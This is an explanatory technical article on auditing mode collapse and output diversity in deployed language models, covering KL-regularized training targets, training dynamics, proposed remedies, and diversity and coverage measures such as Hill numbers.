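# Measuring output diversity and mode collapse in deployed language models through an API

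## What mode collapse is and what an API shows of it

A language model generates a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce many different responses. Mode collapse is the loss of this variety through training, which concentrates most of the probability on one or two answers even though others would be just as acceptable.

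Anyone who can reach a model through an API, an interface by which one program sends requests to another, can look for signs of mode collapse by sending one prompt many times and comparing the replies. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way, which OpenAI runs on its own servers. One task was graph colouring, which means giving every point in a network a colour so that no two connected points share one. The researchers sent 128 puzzles, each with several valid solutions, eight times each. All 1,024 responses were correct, but the eight responses to a puzzle contained only 1.16 different colourings on average, and 95.1% of the pairs of correct responses matched. Even with 512 responses per puzzle, on sets of 32 puzzles, the number of different colourings levelled off far below the number of valid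 solutions.

A draw is one response to one prompt, from a fresh request that carries nothing over from earlier ones. Draws come from the deployed distribution, meaning the probabilities with which the hosted service returns each possible response to that prompt. Besides the model, hidden instructions, sampling settings and safety filters can all affect the response, and an outsider cannot remove them to observe the model alone. An auditor usually has only black-box access, which means they can send prompts and read responses but cannot see the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the training data or the full token probabilities. The auditor therefore has to infer the deployed distribution from draws, within the provider's request limits.

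In statistics, a mode is a peak of a distribution. Here it means a group of responses to one prompt that count as the same answer under a stated rule, called the mode rule, so any count of modes depends on that rule. In the colouring task, a program checks each response and reads off the colours, so two responses with the same colouring belong to one mode even if their wording differs. The rule varies by task. ModeBench, the collection the puzzles come from, also contains arithmetic problems in which the modes are different calculations that reach the same number.

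### How training shapes the distribution

Pretraining adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue a given text in many plausible directions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is next-token prediction on examples of good responses. Reinforcement learning often follows. The model generates responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and an update to the weights makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score may come from a model of human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from an automatic check of correctness.

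Such a reward normally scores one response at a time. As d'Aliberti and colleagues point out, a correct answer gets the same reward however often the model repeats it, so the reward gives no incentive to keep producing alternatives. An answer that starts out slightly more likely is also sampled more often during training, so it is reinforced more and becomes more likely still. In theory, how much variety should survive depends on the reward-weighted target, which is the reference distribution reweighted by the reward.

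Sampling temperature acts later, when the service picks tokens. The software divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a value below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens and a value above 1 spreads it more evenly. D'Aliberti and colleagues found that a higher temperature can bring out more modes, though sometimes with lower accuracy. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, therefore overgeneralises when it claims that post-training makes temperature useless because the model returns much the same responses at every setting.

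### Three claims about low variety

Reports of mode collapse tend to conflate three claims: that the responses vary little, that they vary less than before training, and that they vary less than the task requires.

An auditor can establish from sampled responses alone that a model's output varies little. Low variation is not in itself a fault, since a model asked for the capital of France should answer Paris every time.

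Showing that a model's responses vary less than before post-training requires comparing them with the earlier model's. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) does this for two open families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, comparing each base model with its official instruction-tuned version, which has the same architecture and pretraining data. Given the opening "Once upon a time", the tuned versions produced stories with much less variety of meaning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 through each stage of its post-training, with 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks. Their estimate of the effective number of different responses fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 at the end. On a story-writing task, one of the final models' score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while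 its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so measuring only wording would have shown an improvement.

Some of the lost variety is welcome, since a model that makes fewer mistakes also makes fewer kinds of mistake. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct responses only. They found that 83.4% of the drop remained on a test of following format instructions, and 38% remained on a set of short programming problems. Only the part that remains among correct responses counts as collapse. Outsiders cannot repeat this measurement for most hosted models because the provider does not offer the base model.

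Showing that responses vary less than a task calls for requires a reference from outside the model, which a few tasks provide themselves. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) includes a shuffling task with about 40 items per run, on which ideal random sampling would yield about 39.8 distinct items. Every model fell well short of that, and larger models did no better. Llama-3.2-1B averaged 37.0 distinct items, while the far larger Qwen3.5-397B averaged 31.4.

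Most prompts don't specify a distribution of answers, so the natural reference is what people would write. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and found a river in 80.5% of them. That is a heavy concentration, but the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and models that faithfully copied human habit could produce the same figure. Distinguishing mode collapse from faithful copying would require human answers to the same prompt, which have become hard to get. The researchers ran a small pilot with paid online participants but did not use it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

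Mode collapse is a loss of spread over acceptable modes relative to a stated reference distribution, which may be the base model or the demands of the task. Low variety alone is therefore not mode collapse, which makes the colouring result for GPT-5.6 Sol look less conclusive. d'Aliberti and colleagues define collapse as a decline in variety during training, and they demonstrate it for small open models that they trained. For Qwen2.5-3B, variety fell in 14 of 15 comparisons. They had no earlier version of the hosted model to compare, so their result for it shows only concentration, which is no loss to a user who needs just one valid colouring.

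### Similarity between models, and model collapse

Repetition within one model differs from similarity between models. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied both in *Artificial Hivemind*. To measure repetition, they drew 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and scored how close in meaning the responses were. The average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Randomly paired responses from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, though the current version of the paper acknowledges that this is not a matched baseline for responses to the same prompt. Average similarity between models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models returned an identical motto for a social media page.

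Pooling responses from many models can hide repetition within each one. If fifteen models each returned the same metaphor every time, but a different one from the other models, the pool would look varied even though every model was repeating itself. The evidence on whether different models repeat the same things is mixed. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may bring little real variety, whereas d'Aliberti and colleagues found that responses from two models together covered more solutions than either model alone. The difference in tasks may explain these results, since stock phrases for a motto are common in every model's training text, but nothing comparable favours one valid colouring over another. An audit of a single hosted model measures repetition within that model.

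Model collapse is a different problem from mode collapse, despite the similar name. It arises when developers repeatedly train new models on the output of earlier ones. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) describes how rare cases in the original data disappear over successive generations. Keeping real data in the training pool prevents complete collapse, according to the studies that *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) summarises. The two problems can make each other worse. In *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025), a mathematical study of image generation, variety that the first model has lost is missing from the next model's training data, and the mismatch grows. Samples from one model on one date cannot show this change across generations.

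### Where the term came from

The term "mode collapse" comes from image generation. A generative adversarial network consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a second network, which is trained to distinguish those images from real ones. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced the method, warned that the generator might turn too many different random inputs into the same output, and called this "the Helvetica scenario". The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) calls the problem mode collapse, and describes complete collapse as rare and partial collapse as common. In partial collapse, a generator might produce many images with the same colours and textures, or several views of one dog.

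*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), from the AI safety company Conjecture, brought the term into the discussion of language models trained with human feedback. It compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with the base model davinci. When prompted for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. The original title wrongly attributed the collapse to RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reported that OpenAI had used a different method with the same human feedback data. A reply with early experiments, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, then found the effect to be stronger in text-davinci-002, which was fine-tuned on highly rated samples, than in a model trained with RLHF.

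Later work supports the caution about causes. In the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering, Karouzos and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning alone removed 62% of the base model's variety of meaning, before any training with rewards. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average. This is consistent with the losses that d'Aliberti and colleagues measured under reinforcement learning, because the 93% includes variety among wrong answers, which their measure excludes. But an auditor who finds collapse cannot tell from that alone which stage of training produced it.

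### When variety matters

The most practical reason to care about output diversity is that it makes search more effective. A user with a hard problem can generate many attempts and use a checker to find one that works, but this helps only if the attempts differ. Alternatives are also useful when circumstances change. d'Aliberti and colleagues took eight generated answers to a task, removed one option from the task, such as an ingredient or a colour, and checked whether any of the answers still worked. Models they had trained to retain several modes were more likely to have a valid answer left.

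Lost diversity is easy to miss in creative work. Karouzos and colleagues report that an automated judge preferred the stories of the fully trained Olmo 3 models to those of the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, even though the effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Each reader gets a better story, and only someone who reads many of them notices how similar they are. The loss is also easy to miss on questions with several defensible answers. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, the reasoning version lost 78% of its variety of meaning. Such a model is poorly suited to simulating a population's opinions, and a person who asks it once can't tell which views are missing.

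For many other tasks, users want uniform answers. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) sorts tasks by purpose. In tasks that aim at factual correctness, which Dhingra calls epistemic, variation in substance is an error but variation in wording is harmless. In interactional tasks, such as brainstorming and fiction, variation is the goal. Societal tasks concern the fair representation of groups and cultures, and uniform output leaves people out. Safety tasks, such as refusing dangerous requests, require the same behaviour every time.

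One prompt can serve several purposes. In Dhingra's example, a question about managing severe chronic pain, the facts and safe dosages should stay constant, but the range of treatments should be wide. A single response can cover that range. If a model lists the same five treatments in every draw, there is no variety across draws, but the user still sees all five options. In practice, 132 of the 750 responses that Schaeffer and colleagues collected offered a choice of metaphors instead of just one. Dhingra concludes that variation is a property of the context and not an intrinsic trait of the model, but the argument supports only the narrower claim that the value of variation depends on the task. The amount of variation is still a fact about a particular service and prompt, and an auditor can estimate it. The framework also doesn't resolve conflicts between purposes, so the auditor has to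 decide which parts of a response should vary and state that decision.

An audit then takes these steps:

1. Choose prompts with several acceptable answers, and state the reference distribution.
2. Choose a measure of diversity or coverage, and write down the mode rule.
3. Work out how many draws the question needs.
4. Collect the draws in separate requests, and record the settings.
5. Sort the responses into modes, with wrong or unusable ones set apart.
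6. Estimate the measure and its uncertainty from the sample.
7. Compare the estimate with the reference, and check other explanations for low variety before calling it collapse.

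## How much variety a reward-trained model should show

An auditor needs to know what successful training would have produced before calling concentrated output a failure. For one widely used training objective, a short formula gives the best possible distribution over responses. That distribution may be varied or almost entirely concentrated on one answer, depending on the rewards, the starting model and one setting the developer chooses.

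### The reward-weighted target

A model trained on reward alone can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore often subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from a reference distribution, usually that of the model just before reinforcement learning. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Each response's probability under the trained model is divided by its probability under the reference, and the KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over everything the trained model might produce. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

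Write p(y) for the probability that the trained model gives response y, q(y) for the reference probability and r(y) for the reward. Training then tries to maximise

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The first sum is the expected reward, and the second is the KL divergence. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another must leave the total unchanged, because otherwise that move or its reverse would improve it. Adding probability to y changes the total at the rate r(y) − β log [p(y) / q(y)] − β. This rate must be the same for every response, so log [p(y) / q(y)] equals r(y)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives

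p(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the reward-weighted target. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, set out the same steps formally and note that the objective is strictly concave, so it has only one maximum.

The formula applies to modes as well as single responses, provided that all responses in a mode have the same reward. If the reward also depends on wording, each mode's factor is the average of exp(r/β) over its wordings, weighted by their reference probabilities. When β is small, one wording with an unusually high reward can account for most of that average.

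In this example, a prompt has five acceptable modes, A to E, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The table shows the target for different rewards.

| Mode | Reference | Target, equal rewards | Target, A's reward higher by 3β | Target, A's reward higher by 10β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.931 | 0.99993 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.029 | 0.00003 |
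| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.023 | 0.00002 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.00001 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.000006 |

When all rewards are equal, every probability gets the same factor, which rescaling cancels, so the probabilities don't change. If A's reward is 3β higher than the others, A's probability gets an extra factor of e³, about 20.1. That raises 0.40 to 8.03, while the other four modes still total 0.60. Dividing each value by the new sum, 8.63, gives the probabilities in the fourth column.

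The best distribution keeps some of B to E, even though A scores higher, because dropping them would add slightly more penalty than reward. If those four modes have zero reward, a model that stays at the reference has an average reward of 1.2β and no penalty. A model that always answers A has a reward of 3β and a penalty of 0.92β, which leaves 2.08β. The target has an average reward of 2.79β and a penalty of 0.64β, which leaves 2.16β.

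### Small gaps and equal rewards

The effect of a reward gap depends only on its size relative to β, which developers often set very low. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a common value. At that value, on a reward scale from 0 to 1, a gap of 0.003 produces the fourth column of the table and a gap of 0.01 produces the fifth. A gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio between two responses by e¹⁰⁰, which is more than 10⁴³. Differences in quality that human raters would hardly notice therefore determine almost the whole distribution.

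Equal rewards are normal when an automatic checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The target then keeps the reference's imbalance. A remains eight times as likely as E at any value of β, even a low one that gives the reward more influence. To be as likely as A, E would need a reward higher by β × log 8, about 2.08β.

If the reference model also gives wrong answers, training moves probability from them to the correct answers, increasing the probability of each correct answer by the same factor. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) classifies this shift as successful learning, not collapse.

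When a rarer answer has a higher reward, β determines which answer ends up more likely. Suppose E's reward is 0.1 higher than A's. A stays more likely if β is above 0.048 (0.1 divided by log 8), and E becomes more likely if β is below that. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in a small simulation with two good answers, the rarer of which had the higher reward. The formula predicted a switch at a β of 0.132, and the more likely answer in the trained distribution did change between 0.15 and 0.10.

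### Is the objective designed to collapse?

In a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that mode collapse is a natural consequence of solving the training problem correctly. On this view, better algorithms or more computing power would not help, since they would only bring the model closer to a concentrated target. They informally call a distribution "multimodal" if every high-reward response has a high probability. The target often fails this test when rewards differ and β is small. It also fails when rewards are equal but the reference strongly favours some correct answers over others.

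The first case supports the paper's title more strongly than the second. With equal rewards, the target is exactly as varied as the reference among acceptable answers, and E is rare only because it was already rare in the reference. This is therefore not mode collapse, although it will disappoint a developer who hoped for even coverage.

Juneja and colleagues appear to prove the opposite of the title. They train one model to write subtly flawed reasoning steps and another to catch them, with a KL penalty on both. If the reference model gives every option a positive probability, so does the target distribution, because it multiplies the reference probabilities by an exponential, which is always positive. They infer that the first model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

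The two results are compatible because they follow from the same formula, and the example satisfies both. E turns up about once in 173 draws with a gap of 3β, and about once in 176,000 with a gap of 10β. With a gap of 100β, its probability is about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁵, which is still positive but too small to observe by sampling. Juneja and colleagues note that the target concentrates on the highest rewards as the penalty coefficient approaches zero.

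The proof therefore rules out only probabilities of exactly zero. This is a weak guarantee because the softmax, the function that turns a language model's scores into probabilities, doesn't normally produce exact zeros. For this reason, *Not All Entropy Is Equal* defines collapse as concentration onto a substantially smaller effective set of valid modes. It uses "partial collapse" only for losses that exceed a threshold fixed in advance, and the same rule would suit an audit.

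Some developers reverse the two distributions in the penalty, so that the average runs over the reference model's responses. This version, the forward KL divergence, is said to spread probability more widely. GX-Chen and colleagues show that it has a different target, β q(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Equal rewards again preserve the reference model's imbalance. They argue that, in either version, coverage depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and the sizes of the rewards and reference probabilities. The example suggests that the choice of version matters more for rare modes than they argue. If A's reward is higher by 100β, the forward version still gives A 99.4% of the probability, but E would appear about once in 2,000 draws.

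The paper's experiments show that real training can end far from the target. In one, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. Under the formula, equal rewards should have left the ratio of 1s to 2s unchanged, so unless the base model hardly ever answered 2, these runs ended with much less variety than their target.

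A second experiment used Qwen3-1.7B, chat prompts and a reward model that scores responses on a continuous scale. Ordinary training with GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, barely changed the average number of functionally distinct answers (4.01 before and 3.96 after, with standard errors of about 0.25). The score for variety of meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193. If the distribution that training aims for was as concentrated as the theory implies for unequal rewards, training stopped well short of it.

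### How training overshoots the target

The overshoot is easiest to understand without the KL penalty. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, when every correct answer earns the same reward, any distribution containing only correct answers achieves the maximum expected reward. In the example, a model earns the same expected reward whether it keeps the reference proportions, splits its answers evenly or always answers A.

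A small KL penalty barely breaks the tie. Always answering A incurs a penalty of β × log(1/0.40), or about 0.92β. With β at 0.001, that is less than a thousandth of the reward for one correct answer. A model that has collapsed onto A is therefore far from the best distribution but scores almost as well on the objective.

With so little to separate these distributions, the outcome depends on the path that training takes. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a stripped-down model that chooses directly among a fixed set of outcomes. Training moves its scores in small steps in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. The advantage of an outcome is its reward minus the current average reward. Sinha and colleagues prove that, for outcomes i and j with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ and advantages aᵢ and aⱼ,

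rate of change of log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ aᵢ − pⱼ aⱼ

Each advantage is multiplied by a probability because the model learns from its own samples (on-policy training). The equation therefore measures how strongly training favours answers that are already frequent.

Suppose the model starts out wrong half the time and divides its correct answers in the reference proportions. A then has a probability of 0.20 and E has 0.025. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average reward is 0.5 and every correct answer has an advantage of 0.5. A's score rises at a rate of 0.10 and E's at 0.0125, so A's rises eight times as fast, even though a response in A gets the same reward as one in E. In a numerical solution that treats all wrong answers as a single outcome, A's share of the correct answers rises from 40% to about 69% by the time wrong answers have fallen to 1%, while E's share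 falls from 5% to about 1.7%.

If every response earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the probabilities stop changing, in line with the theorem in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*. Sinha and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they conclude that maximising expected reward makes collapse inevitable, even with equal rewards. In the example, the pull towards A is proportional to the share of wrong answers that remain, so it weakens as the model improves.

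They also claim that the equation holds regardless of any KL penalty. But a penalty changes the objective, and an exact one would pull A and E back towards their original ratio of eight to one. The penalty opposes the collapse, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper, though only weakly when β is small.

The penalty may not work as intended. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comedy of Estimators* that nobody can compute the exact KL divergence over all possible responses, so training software estimates it from samples. Some common implementations then produce the wrong update on average. In one, the penalty's average effect on the update is zero whatever the value of β. The version that GRPO popularised is also biased and does not optimise the intended objective. Even a published β would therefore be a poor guide to how close training kept a model to its reference.

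### Removing the advantage of frequent answers

To remedy this, Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides the reward for each outcome by the outcome's current probability. In practice, the algorithm estimates that probability from a group of responses to the same prompt. If eight of 16 correct responses fall in A and one falls in E, each response in A earns 1 divided by 8/16, or 2, and the response in E earns 16. The rewards for each mode then total 16, so A no longer benefits from having started out more common.

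Under this rule, training converges to a distribution in which each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. If all five modes earn equal rewards, each has a probability of 0.20. If A earns 1.0 and the other four earn 0.9 each, A has a probability of 0.217 and the others have 0.196 each. With β at 0.001, the ordinary target would give those four modes a combined probability of less than 10⁻⁴³.

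Sinha and colleagues illustrate the difference on a grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by seven. Ordinary GRPO found both early in training but ended up at the endpoint with 35 paths almost every time, despite an added bonus for randomness. With inverse probability scaling, the two endpoints kept similar frequencies. Training a language model may similarly favor answers that can be phrased in many ways.

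They also trained Gemma-3 4B on puzzles with a known, finite set of valid answers and measured what share of those answers the model's samples recovered. Compared with ordinary GRPO, inverse probability scaling raised that share from 16.0% to 43.9% on causal inference puzzles, from 31.6% to 90.0% on reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and from 9.5% to 60.7% on logical expressions. These comparisons don't include the starting model, so they don't show how much of its variety either method kept. The gain also depends on tuning. The 43.9% was the best result from 15 combinations of group size and lower limit on the estimated probability, and the worst was 17.6%.

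The method needs outcomes that recur within a group of responses, so it suits puzzles but not essays, where every response may be unique. To use it on free text, a developer would first need a mode rule, as an auditor does. Sinha and colleagues add that the method doesn't carry over directly to algorithms that learn from a separate model's estimates of future reward.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the target instead. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, gives each good answer a bonus of β times the logarithm of how many times less likely it is than the most likely good answer. In the example, B to E would receive bonuses of 0.47β, 0.69β, 1.39β and 2.08β, and all five modes would end up with a probability of 0.20. On the task of answering 1 or 2, the model produced the two numbers about equally often in many runs with this bonus.

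Both remedies remove the reference model's imbalance and prevent further loss of variety. A model trained with either could be more varied than the model it started from, so reinforcement learning does not have to reduce variety.

### What an auditor can infer

Suppose 93% of a hosted model's responses to the example prompt fall in mode A. The developer may have met the training objective exactly, with a reward for A that was 3β higher. The rewards may instead have been equal, and training may have overshot the target. Or the reference model may already have produced A 93% of the time, and reinforcement learning changed nothing.

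Supervised fine-tuning may already have removed much of the variety before reinforcement learning begins, as it did in the reasoning version of Olmo 3. Reinforcement learning that preserved every ratio would also preserve that loss. A developer can therefore meet the reinforcement learning objective and still ship a model much less varied than its base model.

Access to the reference model would help separate these explanations. A higher reward for A alone leaves the proportions among the other modes unchanged, so B stays five times as likely as E. The frequency effect changes those proportions, and in the calculation above it raises the ratio of B to E to more than nine to one. The test isn't conclusive, because unequal rewards among the other modes could also change the proportions. Even if the model had reached its target exactly, comparing it with the reference model would give only the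 reward gap divided by β. A gap of 0.3 with β at 0.1 leads to the same target as a gap of 0.003 with β at 0.001.

An API doesn't expose the rewards or β, and it usually doesn't expose the reference model. An auditor can measure how concentrated the responses are and how rarely users will see the other acceptable answers, but would need the training records to judge whether the developer's training worked as designed.

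## Choosing a measure of diversity and coverage

Measures of diversity can give conflicting results for the same model because they capture different properties. An auditor may want to know how many different answers a model can give, how often two users will receive the same one, or what share of a list of acceptable answers the model produces. The auditor should choose a measure before sampling, since trying several afterwards makes it easy to pick the one with the most striking result.

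The five-mode example shows how much the measures can differ. Below, "before concentration" means the reference probabilities of A to E (0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05), and "after" means the target probabilities when A's reward is 3β higher than the others' (0.931, 0.029, 0.023, 0.012 and 0.006).

### Counting modes and weighing them

The simplest measure is the number of modes with a probability above zero, which counts every mode the model can produce, however rarely. It is 5 both before and after concentration, and it would still be 5 with a reward gap of 10β, when A has 99.993% of the probability.

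The repeat probability is the chance that two independent draws fall in the same mode. Both draws fall in a mode of probability p with probability p², so the repeat probability is the sum of p² over all modes. In the example, the chance that two users who send the same prompt get the same answer rises from 0.275 to 0.867. If m modes were equally likely, the repeat probability would be 1/m, so its inverse gives an effective number of modes, which falls from 3.64 to 1.15.

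A third measure is the exponential of Shannon entropy. The entropy, −Σ p log p, is the average of log(1/p) over the model's responses. It equals log m for m equally likely modes, so its exponential can be read as a number of modes. This number falls from 4.12 to 1.40.

All three are Hill numbers, a family of measures from ecology, where the modes are species and the draws are individual animals or plants. The Hill number of order h is

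(Σ pᵢ^h)^(1/(1−h))

Order 0 gives the number of modes, and order 2 gives the inverse of the repeat probability. The exponent is undefined at order 1, but the formula approaches the exponential of the entropy as the order h approaches 1.

| Hill number | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Order 0: number of modes | 5 | 5 |
| Order 1: exponential of Shannon entropy | 4.12 | 1.40 |
| Order 2: inverse repeat probability | 3.64 | 1.15 |

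If a mode has probability p, its rarity is 1/p, so the reference rarities of A to E are 2.5, 4, 5, 10 and 20. Each Hill number is an average of these rarities, weighted by the probabilities. Order 0 uses the arithmetic mean, order 1 the geometric mean and order 2 the harmonic mean. Large rarities, such as E's 20, affect the arithmetic mean most and the harmonic mean least. If the model stopped producing E and the other modes kept their relative proportions, the order 0 number would fall by 20%, the order 1 number by 13% and the order 2 number by 9%.

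Hill (1973) wrote in *Diversity and Evenness* that diversity measures differ only in their tendency to include or ignore the rarer species. No calculation can determine which tendency is right. Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree (2021) tell ecologists that they must choose how sensitive their measure is to rare and common species, and an auditor of a language model must make the same choice.

The choice of order can reverse which of two models ranks as more diverse. Newman and Peres-Neto describe a similar problem in ecology, where a conservation biologist can protect only one of two communities, one with more species and the other with a more even spread. Suppose one model gives the same answer 80% of the time and divides the rest evenly among 20 others, while a second divides its responses evenly among four. The first model has 21 modes, but only 3.0 effective modes at order 1 and 1.6 at order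 2. The second has four at every order. The first is better for someone willing to ask hundreds of times, and the second for someone who will ask twice. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, recommends comparing several orders for this reason.

Effective numbers are easier to compare than the indices they are computed from. When a model goes from 10 equally likely modes to 20, its variety doubles in an obvious sense, and so does every Hill number. Entropy rises by only 30%, and one minus the repeat probability (the Gini–Simpson index) rises from 0.90 to 0.95. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, compared the factual claims in the output of 27 language models. They chose the Hill number of order 1 partly because it let them call one model twice as diverse as another, which entropy itself would not have allowed. They rejected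 a plain count because it ignores how often each claim appears.

Hill numbers are highest when all modes are equally likely, so a model that gave each of the five modes a probability of 0.20 would score 5 at every order, higher than the reference distribution. *Metric Hub* warns that such evenness is not always desirable. An auditor looking for a loss of diversity should therefore compare the model's score with the reference distribution's value, 4.12 or 3.64 in the example, rather than with the maximum.

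Hill numbers also don't depend on which modes are common. If A and E swapped probabilities, every value in the table's "Before" column would stay the same. An auditor who knows the reference probabilities can detect the swap with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. The distance is 0.35 for the swap and 0.53 for the concentrated model. It measures any departure from the reference, including a move towards greater variety, so it complements an effective number but can't replace one.

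### Separating variety from accuracy

All five modes in the example are acceptable. On tasks where a model can also be wrong, a natural measure is the number of different correct answers in K draws. Let P be the share of all responses that are correct, and let s be the share of those correct responses that fall in a given mode. One draw misses that mode with probability 1 − Ps, and K draws all miss it with probability (1 − Ps)^K. The expected number of different correct modes is therefore

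Σ [1 − (1 − Ps)^K]

with the sum running over the correct modes. d'Aliberti and colleagues point out that this number rises with P even if the shares stay fixed, so a model can produce more different correct answers only because it makes fewer mistakes. Their alternative is pairwise correct-mode diversity, the chance that two correct responses belong to different modes:

1 − Σ s²

This is one minus the repeat probability among correct responses, and it does not include P. The table shows both measures for three versions of the example model.

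| Model | Share correct | Expected correct modes in 8 draws | Pairwise correct-mode diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference proportions, often wrong | 20% | 1.33 | 0.725 |
| Reference proportions, always right | 100% | 3.62 | 0.725 |
| Concentrated, always right | 100% | 1.51 | 0.133 |

Suppose that training turns the first model into the third. The expected number of correct modes rises, which looks like a gain in variety, but the share of pairs of correct responses that match also rises, from 27.5% to 87%. Subtracting the probability of at least one correct answer gives the expected number of correct modes beyond the first. This doesn't remove the problem, because the result is 0.50 for the first model and 0.51 for the third. D'Aliberti and colleagues also report this measure and acknowledge that it still depends on correctness.

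The count in K draws remains the right measure for a user who plans to generate K attempts and wants to know how many usable alternatives to expect, but it cannot show why that number is high or low. Pairwise correct-mode diversity does not reflect how often the model is correct, so a model that is right once in a thousand attempts can score as well as one that is always right. An audit should therefore report it next to the share of correct responses.

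Conditioning on correctness also changes which prompts count. The measure is undefined if a model never answers a prompt correctly, and estimating it takes at least two correct responses. If a model gets better at hard prompts, those prompts enter its average for the first time, and the average can move even if variety on every other prompt stays the same. d'Aliberti and colleagues note this problem in their own comparisons, most of which average each model over its own set of eligible prompts. Comparing models only on prompts that both can answer would avoid the problem but would drop the hardest prompts.

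An average over prompts also depends on whether the auditor converts pairwise diversity to an effective number of modes before or after averaging. The effective number of correct modes at order 2 is 1/(1 − D), where D is the pairwise diversity. Suppose a model always gives the same correct answer to one prompt and spreads its correct answers to another evenly over ten modes. Its pairwise diversities are 0 and 0.9, which average 0.45, and that converts to about 1.8 effective modes. Converting first gives 1 and 10 effective modes, which average 5.5. Both figures are correct, but an auditor has to state which one a report contains.

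### Coverage of a known list

When the acceptable answers are known in advance, the auditor can count how many of them appear in a sample. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) defines coverage as the portion of the set of valid answers that a system's answers represent, and calls it narrow when the number of valid answers reached falls below a threshold that depends on the task. Here, mode coverage is the number of listed modes that appear in the sample divided by the number of modes on the list. A sample that contains only modes A to D from a list of five has a mode coverage of 4/5.

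Other work uses the word "coverage" for different quantities. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), like much research on reasoning, uses it for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Sample coverage, a measure from ecology, is the total probability that the deployed distribution gives to the modes already seen. If ten draws from the concentrated model all fall in A, mode coverage is 0.20, sample coverage is 0.931, and pass@10 is 1 because every answer is acceptable.

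Mode coverage depends heavily on the number of draws. If each response gives one answer, K draws can reach at most K modes. In ModeBench, the list of modes for a graph-colouring puzzle at the easiest level has about six entries on average, and the list for a Python problem has about 229. Eight draws could cover all of a six-entry list but at most 3.5% of a 229-entry list. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without the number of draws and the length of the list.

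The plain version treats every mode on the list as equally important. The reward-weighted form gives each mode a weight for its value and reports the share of the total weight that the sample reaches:

weighted coverage = (total weight of the listed modes found) / (total weight of all listed modes)

The weights in the same formula can also come from other sources, such as the reference distribution. With the reference probabilities as weights, a sample that contains A to D has a coverage of 0.95, since it lacks only E. A sample that contains B to E lacks the most common answer, A, and has a coverage of 0.60. With equal weights, both samples have a coverage of 0.80.

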